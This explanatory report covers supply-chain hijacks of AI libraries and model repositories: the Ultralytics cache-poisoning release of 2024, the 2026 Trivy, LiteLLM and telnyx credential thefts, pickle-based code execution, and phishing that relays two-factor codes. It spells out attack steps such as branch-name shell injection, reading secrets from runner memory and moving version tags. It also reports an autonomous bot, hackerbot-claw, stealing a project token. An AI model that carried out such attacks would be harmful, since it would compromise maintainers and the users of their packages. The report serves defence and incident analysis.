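# Hijacked publisher accounts and release pipelines for AI libraries and models

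## What does a user trust when installing an AI library or loading a model?

Most people who build on AI use software and models made by others, which they download by name from a few public services. A *registry* distributes software packages. The main one for Python, the language of most AI software, is the Python Package Index (PyPI). A *model hub* distributes trained models, and the largest is Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) counted over 60,000 models there in 2022, fifty times as many as on the next largest hub.

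Every library or model name has one or more *publishers*, the people, organisations or automated processes with the right to release files under it. Someone who takes over that right can issue a *hijacked release*, a malicious version under the genuine name, which users receive as an ordinary update. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* on two 2026 hijacks, most malware on PyPI instead comes as a new project, often with a name that resembles a popular one.

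Investigators have documented hijacks of AI libraries in detail since December 2024. There is less evidence about replaced models, and most of it is indirect. Both libraries and models pass through several parties before they reach a user, and each party has its own credential.

### A library, from source code to a user's machine

LiteLLM, for example, is a Python library that lets a program call many companies' language models. According to PyPI, it is installed roughly 15 to 20 million times a week. Its source code is in a public repository on GitHub, a website that stores code under the version-control system Git. Git records each change as a *commit* and labels it with a hash, a long string computed from the contents, so different contents get different hashes.

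Anyone with write access to the repository can change the source. They log in to GitHub with a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone app or a hardware key. GitHub then issues a *session token*, a secret that the browser sends with every later request to keep the user signed in. A thief who copies this token needs neither the password nor the second factor. Programmers also keep keys and tokens on their machines for command-line work, and these give access to the repository too.

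Maintainers then build the package, usually through *continuous integration* (CI), a service that runs a prescribed series of steps whenever the code changes. GitHub's CI service is GitHub Actions. Maintainers list the steps in a *workflow* file in the repository: start a clean machine, fetch the source, install the build tools, run the tests, build the package, and upload it. This automated sequence is called the *release pipeline*.

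More people can alter a package during its automated build and release than the list of programmers suggests. They include anyone who can edit the workflow, and anyone who controls a tool it downloads or files it reuses from an earlier build. The workflow runs without a human login and uses whatever secret it can reach as its credential. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, the attackers who hijacked the Ultralytics image-recognition library in December 2024 got in through a poisoned build cache and then used a leftover upload token.

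PyPI's *Common questions* lists two project roles that can upload releases. A Maintainer can upload them, and an Owner can also add collaborators and delete files or the whole project. An attacker who takes over an account with either role can therefore publish a malicious release. PyPI's *Roles and entities in an organization account* describes how companies and communities can also give a whole team the Maintainer or Owner role on a project, which lets every team member's account publish.

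PyPI has required two-factor login for publishers since the beginning of 2024. This protects the website login, but publishers no longer upload through the website. They upload with an API token, which is one kind of *write token*, a secret string that lets whoever holds it publish or change files without logging in. A PyPI token can cover a single project or every project in the account, and it works until someone revokes it. Creating a new token does require logging in, and PyPI also asks for the password again unless the user has confirmed it within the past hour. A thief who finds an existing token on a laptop or in a build machine's settings needs neither the password nor the second factor.

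With *Trusted Publishing*, a project doesn't need a stored token. PyPI checks that a request comes from a workflow the project has named in advance, then issues a credential that expires after 15 minutes. Attackers can still target the workflow, and PyPI advises maintainers in its security notes to guard it as they would a token.

An *attestation* is a signed statement of the workflow and source used to build a file, and anyone can check it against the file's hash. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, an attestation shows where a file came from but not whether that source can be trusted.

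Last, an installer such as pip fetches the package and its dependencies. The files may pass through a delivery network or a company's own mirror. PyPI publishes a hash for every file, so users can detect a copy that a mirror has altered. The hash does not help against a hijacker, because PyPI also publishes a correct hash for the malicious upload. Once the user runs the library, its code can read and change whatever the user can.

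### A model, from its maker to a user's program

A model can reach users in fewer steps than a library because it may not need a build. Suppose a company has finished training a chat model. It publishes the *checkpoint*, the saved weights with the files needed to run them, in a Hugging Face repository named in the form organisation/model. This is also a Git repository, with commits and branches. An employee can upload the files straight from a laptop or a training server.

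Which employees can do so depends on their role. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes four roles within a resource group, a set of repositories that an organisation manages together. A member with the read role can only view and download. A contributor can change only the repositories they created, while the write role covers every repository in the group and the admin role adds further powers. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues found that any member with write rights could modify every model the organisation owned. They argued that this broke the principle of least privilege, which holds that an account should have only the access its work requires. Resource groups let an administrator restrict access more tightly, but the administrator has to set them up.

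Here too, a token lets whoever holds it act for the account's owner. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes read, write and fine-grained tokens, the last of which the user can limit to particular repositories. What a token can do depends on both its permission and its owner's role, so a senior employee's write token may let its holder change every model the company has published. Logging in from the command line saves an access token on the machine, and Hugging Face's software renews it automatically for as long as the owner keeps using it.

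According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, organisations on Team and Enterprise plans can require their members to use two-factor login. As on PyPI, two-factor login doesn't stop an attacker from using a write token that has already leaked.

Some model makers automate publication. Hugging Face's *GitHub Actions* explains how to copy a GitHub repository to the hub with a write token stored as a GitHub secret, and anyone who subverts that workflow can change the model. On 8 June 2026, the hub introduced its own form of Trusted Publishing, described in Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). Four days later, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), it added service accounts for Enterprise customers, which let automated jobs use an identity that belongs to the organisation instead of an individual employee.

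A commit on the hub also carries an author's name, but the name is weak evidence of who made the commit unless the author signs it cryptographically. In August 2022, Jiang and colleagues found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. That figure is four years old, and signing habits may have changed since.

### What a model repository contains

A typical repository for a chat model holds:

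- **Weights**, the numbers that training produced. Large models come as several files, or shards, with an index that maps each parameter to its shard, as Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes.
- **Configuration**, a small text file with the model's dimensions and design.
- **A tokenizer**, which converts text into the numbered pieces the model works on, and back.
- **A chat template**, a short piece of template code that arranges a conversation, with markers for each speaker, into the single text the model receives.
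- **Custom code**, in some repositories only: Python files for models whose design the standard software does not cover.

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, runs a hub repository's custom code only if the user turns on an option named `trust_remote_code`. Until June 2026, however, custom code for text generation ran without the option if the repository was already a folder on the user's disk. The developers fixed this with the change recorded in SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*. A programmer who turns on the option in a script agrees to run the repository's current code and, unless the script also pins the version, any code that later replaces it.

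Weight files can contain code too, depending on the format. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has traditionally saved weights with *pickle*, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an instruction can look up a function by name and call it with given arguments. A normal file uses this to call the functions that reassemble arrays of numbers. A malicious file names a function that runs commands on the computer, and the loader calls it before the user has even used the model. Recent versions of PyTorch allow only a restricted set of functions by default, which reduces the risk for people who have upgraded.

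*Safetensors*, a format that Hugging Face developed to replace pickle, has no instruction for calling a function. The file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory without executing anything from the file. As with any format, an attacker could still exploit a bug in the loader. Safetensors also doesn't protect against altered weights, which load the same way as the originals.

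### Fixed names and movable names

PyPI and the hub differ most in what a publisher can do to something already published. A PyPI filename combines the project's name, the version number and the package type, and nobody can reuse it, even after deleting the file or the entire project. Stufft (2015) announced the rule in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*, and PyPI's current documentation still gives the reason, which is that a maintainer or an intruder could otherwise change a file secretly.

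A hijacker with a stolen PyPI token therefore cannot change the file that users already rely on. Hijackers usually release a new version instead, which appears in the project's public history. However, the filename rule alone would not stop someone from adding a file to an existing version, because a release can contain several files and different package types have different filenames.

The hub's default branch, called `main`, has no such protection. It points to the latest commit, so anyone with write access can add a commit that replaces the weights without changing the model's name or web page. Tags are more misleading because they look like version numbers. A publisher can move a Git tag such as "v1.0.0" to another commit, which is why PyPI advises maintainers to refer to commit hashes in their workflows. Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security mistakes, has a rule called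 *B615* that flags model downloads that name no revision and those that name `main` or a version tag. Tags on container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, can also be moved.

| What the user requests | Can the contents change? | Fixed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A library by name alone | Yes, with every new release | Exact version and file hash |
| A particular file on PyPI | No, though an Owner can delete it | Already fixed; the hash confirms it |
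| A model by name alone, or its `main` branch | Yes, with every commit | Full commit hash |
| A Git tag, on GitHub or the hub | Yes, if someone moves the tag | Full commit hash |
| A container tag | Yes, if someone moves the tag | Image digest (a hash of the image) |

### What a default load fetches, and what pinning changes

According to the manual for Hugging Face's Python library, a program that loads a model by name alone gets the latest version from `main`. The library looks up the commit `main` currently points to, downloads the files and caches them on the user's disk. It also writes the commit's hash into a small local file that represents `main`, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*.

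At the next load, the library compares again. If nothing has changed, the program uses the copy on disk. If `main` has moved, the library downloads the files that differ and updates its local record. It also keeps the old files. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* includes a sample listing with two stored versions of `bert-base-cased`, an early Google language model.

A replacement model would reach users at different times. A server that loaded the model in spring and has kept running still has those weights in memory, while a new cloud machine with an empty cache downloads whatever `main` holds at that moment.

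*Pinning* means requesting one exact version, commit or file hash instead of the newest. For a model, the programmer sets the `revision` option to the full 40-character commit hash. The library then uses that hash without looking up a branch or tag, so later changes to `main` don't affect the program.

A version number largely identifies what a user installs when adding a Python library. A lock file identifies it fully by recording the exact version and hash of every package in the installation, including dependencies. The common command `pip freeze` is not enough, according to PyPI's guidance, because it records versions without hashes.

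Many users don't pin the versions of the libraries they install. During the LiteLLM hijack of 2026, users downloaded the malicious versions over 119,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes, or about 780 times a minute. PyPI's staff compared this with the library's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and concluded that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version. The estimate is rough because it assumes that traffic in those hours was typical. It also counts installs rather than users, and many installs may come from automated systems that repeatedly reinstall the same software. It covers only one library and doesn't measure how many programs pin their models.

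Pinning also blocks security fixes, so somebody has to decide when to update the pin. If the new version has been hijacked and nobody has noticed yet, the pin will keep the malicious file in place.

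## How were the Ultralytics releases hijacked in December 2024?

Ultralytics, a company in Maryland, makes a family of image-recognition models called YOLO. Programmers use its Python library, `ultralytics`, to train these models and to find objects in pictures and video. PyPI had served about 68 million downloads of the library by early 2025, according to *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (2025) by William Woodruff, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits who had published a detailed investigation within days of the attack. Other AI tools depend on the library, so many people had it without choosing it. It was in 10% of the cloud environments in Wiz's data, according to the company's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*.

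Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker published four hijacked releases of the Ultralytics library. The attacker broke in through the project's build automation and put malware on PyPI. According to Wiz, until shortly before then, security researchers testing build automation had carried out most known break-ins of this kind.

### How a branch name became a command

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub. They copy the repository to their own account (the copy is a *fork*), edit it on a branch with a name of their choice, and open a *pull request* to ask the maintainers to merge the result. Many projects automatically run a workflow on each pull request, for example to test the code. GitHub's ordinary trigger for these workflows, `pull_request`, withholds the project's secrets when the request comes from a fork, because a stranger may have written the code.

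GitHub offers the `pull_request_target` trigger for tasks that need more access, such as labelling pull requests. According to GitHub (2026), these workflows run with the project's own token and secrets, and can access the cache of its default branch. They are safe only if they never execute anything supplied by the person who opened the pull request.

Ultralytics used this trigger for `format.yml`, a workflow that tidied up incoming changes. One of its steps came from `ultralytics/actions`, a separate repository where the company kept shared automation. That step inserted the pull request's branch name into a line of shell commands. GitHub fills in the name before the shell reads the line, so the shell treats the name as part of the code and runs any command it contains, even if the programmer put quotation marks around the name.

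StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines, describes these as separate flaws in two repositories, the unsafe handling of names in `ultralytics/actions` and the privileged trigger in the main project. Its staff copied the Ultralytics repository, opened a pull request with a malicious branch name, and received the workflow's secrets on a server they controlled.

Ultralytics had already fixed the same kind of flaw before the December attack. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported it in `ultralytics/actions` on 14 August 2024, and the company released a fix that day, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Ten days later, a new version reintroduced the flaw. The public advisory on the August report, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-7x29-qqmq-v6qc ultralytics/actions*, describes an attacker using a crafted branch name against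 a workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger, and the December attack closely followed that description.

### The pull requests

According to Snyk's timeline, the attack began on the evening of 3 December, when one GitHub account tested a token-stealing script in a pull request to Ultralytics. The next day another account, `openimbot`, opened two draft pull requests (proposals marked as unfinished) at 19:33 and 19:57 UTC. The workflow ran automatically, so no maintainer had to read or merge either one.

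The `openimbot` account had a long record of contributions to other projects, then a gap from the end of August to early December. ReversingLabs, a software security company, considered whether someone had taken over the account during the gap, but cautioned that this may not be right. Ultralytics traced the activity to a user in Hong Kong.

The attacker soon deleted the script that the branch name had fetched, but GitGuardian, which scans public GitHub commits for leaked secrets, had kept a copy. The script searched the build machine's memory for the token that gives access to the project's build cache and sent it to a temporary web address. It reused code that Khan had published seven months earlier to demonstrate the technique. GitGuardian's staff think that the first pull request succeeded and that the attacker never uploaded the script for the second.

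Woodruff lists four credentials that the attacker took from `format.yml`: the workflow's temporary GitHub token, a longer-lived token for the project's bot account `UltralyticsAssistant`, the cache token, and an API token for PyPI. The script GitGuardian recovered looked only for the cache token and the cache's address, so the theft of the other three is partly an inference. The inference is strong because somebody later used both the bot account and a PyPI token, and StepSecurity describes a related script that collects every secret in the workflow. The email address of that script's author used the same web domain as the malware.

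### How the official workflow came to publish malware

A build downloads many of the same files each time, and GitHub lets a workflow save them in a cache for the next run. *Cache poisoning* means planting altered files in that cache so that a later, trusted build reuses them.

GitHub separates caches by branch, which would normally keep a stranger's files out of a release. But a job triggered by `pull_request_target` runs as part of the default branch, so it could write to the cache that the release workflow read. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) points out that maintainers could not spot this in GitHub's interface, which did not show that a cache entry came from a job handling a stranger's input.

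Khan had described the technique in May 2024, in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024). In a test, he had used it to show that he could reach the credentials for deploying the website of Angular, Google's web application framework. He also told GitHub that a stolen cache token kept working for six hours, even after the job had ended. GitHub confirmed the finding, judged that it posed no significant security risk, and closed the report. Two years later, it blocked this attack path by stopping workflows that outsiders can trigger from writing to the default branch's cache, according to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026).

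The Ultralytics release workflow restored a pip cache that the attacker had altered. When the workflow built the package, code from the cache ran on the build machine and changed two of the library's files, adding a cryptocurrency miner. The workflow then uploaded the altered package to PyPI as usual.

The attacker also needed to trigger a release. The workflow could publish after any change to the main repository, but it first checked that Glenn Jocher, the company's founder and chief executive, had made the change. Someone removed this check, and at 20:50 UTC on 4 December the bot account pushed a change that started a release. Version 8.3.41 appeared on PyPI a minute later, 78 minutes after the first of the two pull requests. Woodruff thinks the attacker was operating the bot, probably with its stolen token.

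The library's code on GitHub contained no miner, and the release notes looked ordinary. According to *pypi ultralytics 8.3.41*, they announced a new option for processing images in batches, some changes to the documentation and corrected links.

### Discovery, and a fix with the same malware

Many users first noticed something was wrong because mining kept their processors busy. Google Colab, a service that runs Python programs on Google's computers, automatically detects mining and blocks the accounts responsible. At 23:46 UTC, less than three hours after the release, a user complained that Colab had blocked their account for mining.

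Early the next morning, a developer who goes by "metrizable" compared the package on PyPI with the code on GitHub and found differences. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* credits this comparison with uncovering the malicious code. The developer opened a public report at 05:34. At 05:35 a user reported mining to the ComfyUI Impact Pack, an image-generation add-on that depends on the library. Wiz says the ComfyUI warning came first, but Snyk's timeline places it a minute after the developer's report, and the Colab complaint came well before both. At 07:50 another user reported that their processor was running at 100%. The release was removed from PyPI at 09:15.

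Jocher then started a new release, 8.3.42, as a safe replacement, but it contained the same malicious code. ReversingLabs explains that the maintainers had not yet found the point of entry, and they built the replacement with the compromised pipeline. Users who upgraded to get rid of the miner installed it again. This version stayed up for an hour. According to TechTarget, Jocher then wrote that malicious code appeared to have been injected into the deployment workflow. Ultralytics stopped automatic releases, blocked `openimbot`, and published a clean version, 8.3.43, the same day.

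Another clean version, 8.3.44, followed on 6 December. Anyone checking old installations may find both clean versions listed as affected, because the official Python advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), gives one continuous range from 8.3.41 up to the fix in 8.3.47.

### The leftover token

Ultralytics had fixed the immediate flaw but had not revoked its old credentials. The project had been publishing through Trusted Publishing, but its workflow secrets still included a PyPI API token, which PyPI said probably dated from before the switch. Adopting Trusted Publishing does not cancel older tokens, since some projects have good reasons to use both.

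On 7 December, about 36 hours after 8.3.42 was removed, the attacker used this token to upload two more versions directly to PyPI, which required no pull request, cache or access to the repository. Khan announced at 04:00 UTC that both were malicious, but they remained available for another six hours.

In the public discussion, Khan wrote that Ultralytics should assume all its secrets were compromised and replace them, and that he was "shocked that wasn't the immediate reaction" (quoted in Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*).

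| Version | Available on PyPI (UTC) | Exposure window | How the attacker published it | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 Dec 20:51 to 5 Dec 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Official workflow with a poisoned cache | Mined cryptocurrency once a program created a YOLO model |
| 8.3.42 | 5 Dec 12:47 to 13:47 | 1 h | Official workflow; a maintainer started the release | Same as 8.3.41 |
| 8.3.45 | 7 Dec 01:41 to 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Old PyPI token | Sent out environment variables on import |
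| 8.3.46 | 7 Dec 02:27 to 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Old PyPI token | Mined cryptocurrency on import, on Linux only |

The *exposure window* is the time during which users can install a hijacked release. Counting the overlap on 7 December only once, users could install at least one of the four versions for just under 22 hours.

### What the four versions did

Mining earns cryptocurrency for computation, so someone who mines on other people's machines keeps the coins while the victims pay for the electricity or cloud service. The attacker used XMRig, a freely available program that mines Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for anonymity.

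In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) analysed the code of each version for HiddenLayer, an AI security company. When a program created a YOLO model, the first two versions checked what kind of computer they were on, downloaded a miner for Linux or recent Macs, started it in the background and deleted the downloaded file. Installing the library alone did not start the miner. In the two later versions, the malicious code ran as soon as a program imported the library.

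Snyk and ReversingLabs describe all four versions as miners or downloaders of miners. However, the code that Schulz and colleagues printed from 8.3.45 sent the machine's environment variables and a list of the files in the current folder to a web address. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. Removing the package would not have made those keys safe again, so anyone who ran 8.3.45 had reason to replace them.

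The attacker had used a free service to collect this data, and Schulz and colleagues could open the same pages. The service kept only the first 100 messages at each of two addresses, one for Linux and one for Macs. The first Linux message arrived 51 seconds after the release appeared on PyPI, and the Linux address was full 43 seconds later. The Mac address took 70 seconds to fill. Each machine sent two messages, so the researchers estimated about 50 machines per address. Of the 196 messages still there, 94 came from GitHub Actions and 91 from Docker containers, isolated environments that often run automated jobs. Only five came from Linux machines outside containers and cloud services.

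Most of these early installations were therefore probably automatic. The figures cover only about the first minute and don't include a total number of victims. Schulz and colleagues also noticed that someone had deleted four messages from the Mac address, perhaps the attacker's own tests.

Woodruff considered the project lucky that the attacker had done something "relatively harmless and noisy". That is hard to dispute for the versions that mined cryptocurrency, because blocked accounts and overloaded processors were among the first signs of the hijack. A release that only copied keys, as 8.3.45 did, would have produced neither sign. Khan caught 8.3.45 within hours, but the earlier attack had already drawn investigators to the project.

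### Telling the two phases apart

Each release that Ultralytics' workflow published carried attestations. Sigstore, the signing system PyPI uses for them, records each signature in a *transparency log*, a public record in which others can detect if anyone changes or deletes an entry.

Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations, which showed PyPI's staff and outside researchers that both had come through the project's own workflow and that nobody had uploaded them with a token. The malicious code was therefore either in the repository or added during the build. It was not in the repository, so investigators turned to the build and eventually to the cache. The attestations also gave a signed time and an exact commit for each release, which Woodruff used to check the cache theory against other events.

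Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations, and nothing in the repository's activity matched them. This pointed to an upload with a token.

In Ultralytics' security advisory, Jocher described the incident as "a sophisticated supply chain attack that bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff disagreed that the attacker had bypassed signing, because the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had verified them correctly. He also argued that the attack was not sophisticated in most respects, because the attacker had used a ready-made script against a kind of weakness that had been public since at least 2021. PyPI's own analysis, published on 11 December, stated that the attack had used no security flaw in PyPI. Gooding (2024), in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, treats that statement as refuting Jocher's claim.

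For the first two versions, Woodruff and PyPI are clearly right. The attestations were accurate, since the named workflow had built those files from the named commit, but they didn't cover what was in the cache. Khan had pointed out in May that a user can read a workflow file and decide that it looks unsafe, but can't inspect the cache that went into a build. Jocher's wording fits the other two versions slightly better, since the attacker did publish them without any signing. But the attacker didn't have to break any protection there either, because PyPI accepts uploads without attestations and installers were not yet checking for them.

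The attestations helped investigators after the attack but did not protect anyone who installed the library during it. PyPI had introduced them only in November, and according to Gooding, only 9% of its 360 most-downloaded packages offered them for their latest release in December. If the attacker had chosen another popular library, investigators would probably have had less evidence.

### Was a malicious model involved?

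During the investigation, a developer affiliated with Ultralytics mentioned that security scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several of the company's models as malicious. If the attacker had also replaced models, the attack would have been much more serious, because removing the hijacked library versions would have left the replaced models in place.

Schulz and colleagues investigated and were confident that these were false alarms. The models were pickle files, and the scanners had flagged their calls to `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach dangerous functions, but the Ultralytics files used it to fetch an ordinary part of the model's detection code. The researchers found no sign of a malicious model file in the attack, only edits to the library's Python source.

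They checked for hidden code. They do not report comparing the numbers in the files with trusted copies, which they would have needed to do to find out whether someone had altered the weights. Nothing else about the incident suggests that anyone had.

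## How do attackers steal the right to publish a library?

The attacker who hijacked Ultralytics released two versions through the project's own workflow and two more with a leftover PyPI token. In the hijacks of LiteLLM, telnyx and PyTorch Lightning in spring 2026, attackers bypassed the projects' workflows and uploaded malicious files to PyPI with a working credential. Attackers can get such a credential through a compromised tool in a project's build, or steal it from a maintainer with a fake login page or malware. Malware inside one hijacked package can also collect the tokens needed to hijack another.

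Investigators usually learn what kind of credential an attacker used before they learn how the attacker got it. An upload leaves traces in the registry's records, but the theft often happens on a machine that only the victim can examine.

| Target, 2026 | How the attacker published | How the attacker got the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy (security scanner), 19 March | Took over the project's bot account and version tags | Established: a token theft in February, then an incomplete clean-up |
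| LiteLLM, 24 March | Uploaded directly to PyPI | Suspected: a malicious copy of Trivy |
| telnyx, 27 March | Uploaded directly to PyPI with a stolen token | Disputed: Trivy, or the malware in LiteLLM |
| PyTorch Lightning, 30 April | Uploaded directly to PyPI | Unknown |

### A build tool that copies secrets

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known security flaws. Many projects run it automatically in their builds. Some install the program, and others use an *action* called `trivy-action`. An action is a ready-made workflow step that a project can use by naming it.

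The attack on Trivy began with the same kind of weakness as the attack on Ultralytics. *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) reports that on 28 February 2026 an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw exploited a `pull_request_target` workflow in Trivy's repository. The bot stole a personal access token, a long-lived key that lets its holder act on GitHub as the account that created it. The attacker used the token to make the repository private and delete most of its past releases.

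Aqua Security disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. The attacker kept access through those that still worked, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attacker used the project's bot account to release a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also moved nearly all the version tags of `trivy-action`, and all seven tags of a related action, to malicious commits. Projects that requested these actions by version tag ran the new code in their next build, although nobody had edited their workflows.

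The attacker disguised the commits behind the moved tags by copying the author, date and message of the commit each one replaced, so the history looked normal at a glance. But the forged commits lacked the signatures that GitHub had put on the originals, and commits supposedly from 2021 or 2022 came directly after one made in March 2026.

Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that a counterfeit version of the standard step for fetching source code added the malware during the release build. As with Ultralytics, the malicious code never entered the project's repository, which made it harder to find.

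Aqua Security's response left gaps, and on 22 March the attacker got back in, published two more malicious container images and made some of the company's internal repositories public.

### Why a scanner could read a publishing token

A CI service starts a machine for each job and gives the job its secrets, often as environment variables. Any program that the job starts inherits those variables. If one job both scans the code and publishes the package, the scanner can read the publishing token, even though it doesn't need it, because it runs on the same machine and under the same user as the publishing step.

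The malicious `trivy-action` also took secrets that were not in its own variables. On GitHub's Linux build machines, a step can gain administrator rights without a password. The malware used those rights to search the memory of the program that runs the job, where GitHub keeps each secret with a label identifying it as a secret. It encrypted what it found, sent it to the attacker and then ran the real Trivy scan, so the maintainers saw the results they expected.

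GitHub warns that one compromised action can reach every secret configured for a repository. But Sharma found that when a project passed all its secrets to a shared workflow, which is a common arrangement, only the secrets that the workflow referred to were in memory. Giving each job fewer secrets therefore limits what an attacker can steal.

The attack works only if the build fetches the malicious version. If the tool is unpinned, anyone who can publish it can run code inside the build without the project's approval. A project that had pinned `trivy-action` to a commit hash would have kept the old code when the tags moved.

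Automatic updates can undo that protection. The open-source project k8gb used Renovate, a program that proposes updates to a project's dependencies. According to Sharma, Renovate opened a pull request that changed the hash for `trivy-action` to that of a malicious commit. The project's workflow then ran on the pull request and contacted the attacker's server.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

On 24 March, five days after the malicious Trivy release, an attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and then 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both contained malware that collected credentials. Neither had a matching release on GitHub, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concludes from early evidence that the attacker had bypassed the official pipeline.

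LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer blamed their build setup. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list three problems:

- Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, a CI service.
- That environment held long-lived credentials for PyPI and for two services that distribute container images.
- The security scan installed Trivy without pinning it.

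They believe a compromised Trivy ran during the scan and read the credentials. Boost Security found more than 230 secrets in the job that ran the scan, including PyPI passwords, GitHub tokens, and keys for cloud services and language models.

PyPI and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) both give the exposed token and the compromised Trivy as the cause, without qualification. However, Boost Security checked the build logs and found a problem with this explanation. LiteLLM's scan installed Trivy from Aqua Security's Linux package repository, which supplied the clean version 0.69.3 in every run that Boost sampled between 19 and 24 March. The malicious version had gone out through GitHub downloads and container images instead. LiteLLM didn't use `trivy-action` either, so the moved tags could not have affected it.

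Trivy is still Boost's working hypothesis. Another job or a developer's computer could have downloaded the malicious version from GitHub or run the container image, but nobody has publicly identified the machine. Boost also looked for a workflow that a stranger could have exploited through a pull request, as happened at Ultralytics, and found none that would have worked.

The evidence that the same group attacked both projects is stronger. The malware in `trivy-action` contained the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", and the LiteLLM attacker wrote "teampcp owns BerriAI" on repositories belonging to BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM. Aqua Security notes that someone could have planted the name, but considers the attribution plausible because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools. Even if TeamPCP carried out both attacks, it may not have got LiteLLM's token through Trivy. In its notice,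 LiteLLM also raised the possibility that the attacker had compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. Dholakia and Jaff called the Trivy explanation their "present understanding" and brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to confirm the source.

### From LiteLLM to telnyx, perhaps

Three days later, the group hijacked `telnyx`, a Python library for the telecommunications company Telnyx's services. The attacker uploaded version 4.87.1 at 03:51 UTC on 27 March. A one-letter mistake stopped the malware from running, so the attacker uploaded a corrected version, 4.87.2, 16 minutes later. The attacker had obtained the project's PyPI token and used it to bypass the release pipeline, according to the company's advisory, reproduced in Averlon's *GHSA-955r-262c-33jc* (2026).

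Sources give two explanations for how the attacker got that token. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3* (2026) and PyPI both attribute the theft to Trivy, but they are not independent sources, because Mike Fiedler, a PyPI security engineer, coordinated the advisory. In *TeamPCP Strikes Again*, Raj and Misal (2026) say the malware in LiteLLM is more likely to have taken the token. That malware had copied environment variables and settings files from machines where it ran, and a machine used by a Telnyx developer or build may have had both LiteLLM and the token on it, though Raj and Misal don't show that any did.

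Raj and Misal make a strong case that one group was behind both hijacks. The malware in each library encrypted stolen data with the same public key, and only someone with the matching private key can decrypt it. A copycat could have reused the public key to frame TeamPCP, but couldn't have read the stolen data. The shared key doesn't show where the token came from, since TeamPCP could have taken it through either Trivy or LiteLLM. Telnyx (2026) wrote in its security notice that it was still investigating.

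### Phishing a publisher

Attackers can also trick a publisher into logging in to a fake website. In July 2025, people who had published projects on PyPI received emails asking them to verify their email address. The link led to a copy of PyPI's website whose address had a "j" in place of the final "i". The attacker used access gained this way to release malicious versions of `num2words`, a library that writes numbers out as words.

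In September 2025, an attacker used a similar email to trick Josh Junon, who maintained several of the most widely used packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The email told him to update his two-factor login. He entered his details on a fake site, and the attacker then published malicious versions of more than a dozen packages. None of these were AI libraries, but AI publishers log in to the same registries in the same way.

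Many publishers use a phone app that shows a new six-digit code every 30 seconds. A fake site can get past these codes by relaying the login as it happens:

1. The publisher opens the fake site and enters a username and password.
2. The fake site immediately sends them to the real registry.
3. The registry asks for the code. The fake site shows the same request to the publisher.
4. The publisher types in the code, and the fake site forwards it before it expires.
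5. The registry accepts the login and issues a session token. The token goes to the fake site, because that is the computer that logged in.
6. The attacker loads the session token into a browser and uses the account as the publisher. They can then create a write token, which keeps working after the session ends.

Two-factor login worked as designed here. The registry checks the second factor at login and then accepts the session token alone. Some sites require a fresh check before sensitive changes. PyPI, for example, asks for a password before creating an API token, but a phishing site has just collected that password.

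Hardware security keys and passkeys resist this attack because they tie the login to the website's address. When a publisher registers one, the device creates a private key for that site and gives the registry the matching public key. At the next login, the registry sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the open page, and the device signs both. A fake site has a different address, so the device has no key for it. Even if an attacker obtained a signature there, the registry would reject it because it would cover the wrong address.

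Codes from an app or a text message aren't tied to a particular website, so the publisher has to notice if the address is wrong. The same is true of phone prompts that only ask the user to approve a login. PyPI recommends a phishing-resistant method such as a hardware key. An account that also accepts codes is still exposed, because the fake site can ask for a code instead.

### Malware on a publisher's computer

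A security key can't protect a session after login. The browser stores the session token, and malware on the publisher's computer can copy it, often along with saved passwords. The attacker can then use the account from another computer, which is called *session hijacking*. This works until the session expires or someone ends it, unless the site detects unusual activity and asks for another login.

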